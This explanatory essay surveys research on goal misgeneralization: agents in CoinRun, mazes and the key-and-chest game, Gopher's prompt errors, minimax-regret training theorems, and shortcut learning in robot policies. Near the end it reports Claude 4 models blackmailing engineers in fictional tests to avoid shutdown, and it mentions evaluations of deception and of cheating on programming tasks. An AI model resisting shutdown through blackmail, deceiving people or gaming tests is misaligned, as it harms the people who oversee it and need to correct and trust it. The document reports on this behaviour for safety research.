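*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner often went ahead in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

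When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a capability failure, because the agent could no longer do anything useful. When they gave it a partner that always went in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing reward, scoring worse than if it had stood still. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

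The distinction matters because fixing one failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of what earns reward. A more accurate model makes the agent more capable in new places, but if its estimate of reward is wrong, it will also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

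Goal misgeneralization can even require varied training. An agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize moves and act incoherently in a new level. It needs skills that work in new levels before it can use them to pursue the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

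Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied widely, but the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin and often ran past it. Agents from several training runs behaved this way.

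The success rate alone can hide this behaviour, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin, and raising the share reduced it further. Varying the layouts alone had not achieved this, because running right was never a mistake in any of them.

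### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

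In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow diagonal line, so its colour and shape never appeared separately. When the agent was tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, which were the only source of reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

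Short training episodes can also hide the difference between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

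Similar errors occur outside games and without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and each example included questions to the user about their values before the answer. Given $6+2$, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. It had apparently learned to always output at least one question.

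Their example from a deployed system is less certain. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. It may have learned to be informative because its training contained few harmful requests. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so their ratings may have favoured such advice. In that case the model learned what the ratings rewarded, and the example isn't goal misgeneralization.

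### Why the wrong goal loses so little reward

Suppose getting the coin earns a reward of 1, and 2% of training levels have the coin away from the end. An agent that seeks the coin always gets it, while an agent that just runs right misses it in that 2% of levels and so averages 0.98.

| Share of levels with a moved coin | Average return of the runner | Loss compared with the coin-seeker |
|---|---|---|
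| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses only 0.02 of average return, and training may fail to remove that difference. The loss would be even smaller in the real game, because the agent gets more than half of the moved coins by accident.

The runner's regret, the return it loses compared with the best possible policy, is 1 in each level with a moved coin and 0 in the rest. A curriculum that selects levels with high regret will therefore train the agent on levels with a moved coin. If these make up half of training, running right loses an average of 0.50 per level.

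*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this as two theorems. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is ideal for the false goal can do badly there on the true one. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the false goal everywhere, because doing so lowers its average return by at most $\alpha$. This theorem applies to ordinary domain randomization, which maximizes average return.

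The other theorem concerns minimax regret, which looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\left[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\right],$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and so in any mixture of the levels. If the agent observes only part of the level, the bound also has to include the regret that no policy can avoid.

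Reducing the largest regret to $\varepsilon$ is much harder than reducing the average regret to $\varepsilon$. The runner in the example is within 0.02 of the best average return, but its largest regret is 1. The theorem guarantees a good result if training finds a policy with low regret in every level, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

Maximizing the lowest return wouldn't give the same protection, because one impossible level would leave the runner and the coin-seeker with the same lowest return.

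### How well regret-based training worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the false goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. The share of levels that distinguished the true goal from the false one ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and they also tested zero and 100%.

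Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the false goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% made a large difference, so the necessary share depends on the task.

The regret-based methods were level replay and ACCEL, which also edits levels. Both usually trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels came up at random. In the corner maze, the agent learned the true goal with every regret-based method when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and with some methods when even fewer were. When ACCEL computed regret using the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three mazes, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

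That value is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This worked badly in the key maze, where the distinguishing levels had few chests. The agent rarely earned a high return in those levels by chance, so its estimated regret stayed too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

Training also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. Replay can repeat a distinguishing level only after the generator has produced one, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the true goal even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level.

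The designer doesn't have to know in advance which false goal the agent might learn. But the method still needs a simulator that can create situations where the false goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those situations. For the kitchen robot, the simulator must be able to move the cup away from the sink, and the reward must depend on fetching the cup.

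### Large robot datasets made of narrow parts

Robots that learn from demonstrations can pick up false cues in the same way. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines datasets that different teams collected in different places. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 of these datasets. Each contained far less variety than common image datasets, and there was hardly any overlap between images from different datasets. A policy can therefore recognize a dataset from its camera angle or background and guess the task without using the instruction.

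Three policies trained on the collection behaved similarly in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they picked up a can of Coke. Picking up the can is a task that appears only in another of the combined datasets.

Xing and colleagues measure such a link with the *normalized mutual information*

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

Here $u$ is something relevant to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ is something irrelevant, such as the camera position. $I$ measures how much one reveals about the other, and $H$ measures how varied each one is. Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks or camera positions in common, and each contains $k$ equally frequent tasks and $k$ equally frequent camera positions, paired at random. Then

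$$\bar I=\frac{1}{1+\log_2 k},$$

which is 1 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$ and 0.25 for $k=8$. More variety within each dataset weakens the link, but the camera position still shows which dataset a picture came from. If both datasets contained the same camera positions equally often, the position would reveal nothing about the task.

Adding variety in the wrong way can make generalization worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and camera fell to zero, because each position now identified a single task.

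They also fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm. One camera position always came with one object and instruction, and a second position always came with another. They then tested the arm with these pairings swapped. People scored how strongly it followed the camera cue instead of the instruction, with 0 meaning not at all:

| Training data | Reliance on the camera cue | Success with swapped pairings |
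|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though its recordings never showed the original objects from the opposite camera. This suggests that combined datasets may need to share some conditions but don't have to include every combination. But the real-world experiment was small, and the work doesn't identify which cues policies use after training on the full collection. He and Xu connect such shortcuts to negative transfer, where additional data make a policy worse.

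### Does "goal" describe anything in the network?

Shah and colleagues define a model as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. They therefore don't have to settle whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or only a habit of moving right. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could also perform the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training.

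Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test. For a path $\tau$ that the agent takes, they compare

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first expression averages over rewards $R$ that the agent might be seeking, and the second over fixed rules $d$ for responding to the surroundings without seeking anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. If the first probability is higher and the true reward is low, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, this method gave paths to the target's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for mostly random paths. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments.

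Another of their tests suggests that a network needn't have one consistent goal. They made CoinRun's end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which predicts return during training, assigned the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different cues from the same reward.

Better evidence that the word is useful comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some had a single target, while others trained on one target and then another. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairings, many of them unfamiliar. If an agent has stable preferences, one score per object should predict its choices:

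$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects.

The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents trained on one target and then another were still drawn to features of the first. A simple model of how preferences change, fitted only to agents trained on one target, also predicted the choices of agents trained on two in sequence. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem followed colour. The cue an agent adopts evidently depends on details of the task and training.

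These results justify using goals to predict the networks' behaviour, but they don't show that the networks represent a goal explicitly or plan towards it. The evidence is also limited to small mazes, one type of network and one training run per sequence of targets.

### Did training ever specify the intended goal?

If the coin is always at the end, the training data fit "reach the end" just as well as "get the coin". One could argue that the agent made no mistake and that the designers expected it to guess what they meant. Shah and colleagues largely accept the premise, describing the feedback in such cases as correct but insufficient to single out one goal.

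*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. If two goals have the same best policies in every training condition but conflict strongly in some other condition, training may produce a highly capable agent that pursues the unintended goal. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

The objection is convincing for the yellow gem, since nothing in training made a red line the better choice. It is weaker when the training data identify the right goal. When 1% of the maze levels distinguished the cheese from the corner, reward clearly favoured the cheese. The agent that collected shields had never received a reward for one. The agent that followed the wrong partner could observe its own losses. In such cases, training specifies the goal but gives the agent too little practice at distinguishing it from the false one.

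When the data fit more than one goal, earlier training can determine which one the model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on.

### Is more variety eventually enough?

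In CoinRun and the game with monsters, adding the right situations fixed the problem, but it is hard to know which situations are missing. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay constant during training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants when its user really wants to meet friends in whatever way suits her, and adding more restaurants to its training would not reveal the difference.

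An agent could instead keep track of several goals that fit its training and ask a person when those goals would lead to different actions. This doesn't require training on every situation, but an agent that acts on its own only when all the goals lead to the same action may ask too often to be useful.

Experiments on current language models suggest that even superficial variety can help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models used software tools in these tests, but nearly all their training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats. The team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the training chats, without changing the users' requests. The models then behaved better in the tests, even though the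 tools were of no use for those requests. The team's introduction calls the reduction in bad behaviour substantial, but a passage quoted by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026) describes a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the models improved, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The content of the examples also mattered. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well, although they were much less similar to the tests.

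In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI varied the subject matter by replacing 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution in twelve areas, including law, education and health. On 44 of 53 separate evaluations, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and performance fell significantly on three.

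When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Good behaviour can therefore spread well beyond the situations used to teach it. The health-only model and the model trained on twelve areas were each compared with a baseline that had none of these conversations, so the results don't show how much difference it makes to train on twelve areas instead of one. The evaluations also can't reveal that a model relies on a false cue if the cue holds in training and in every evaluation.
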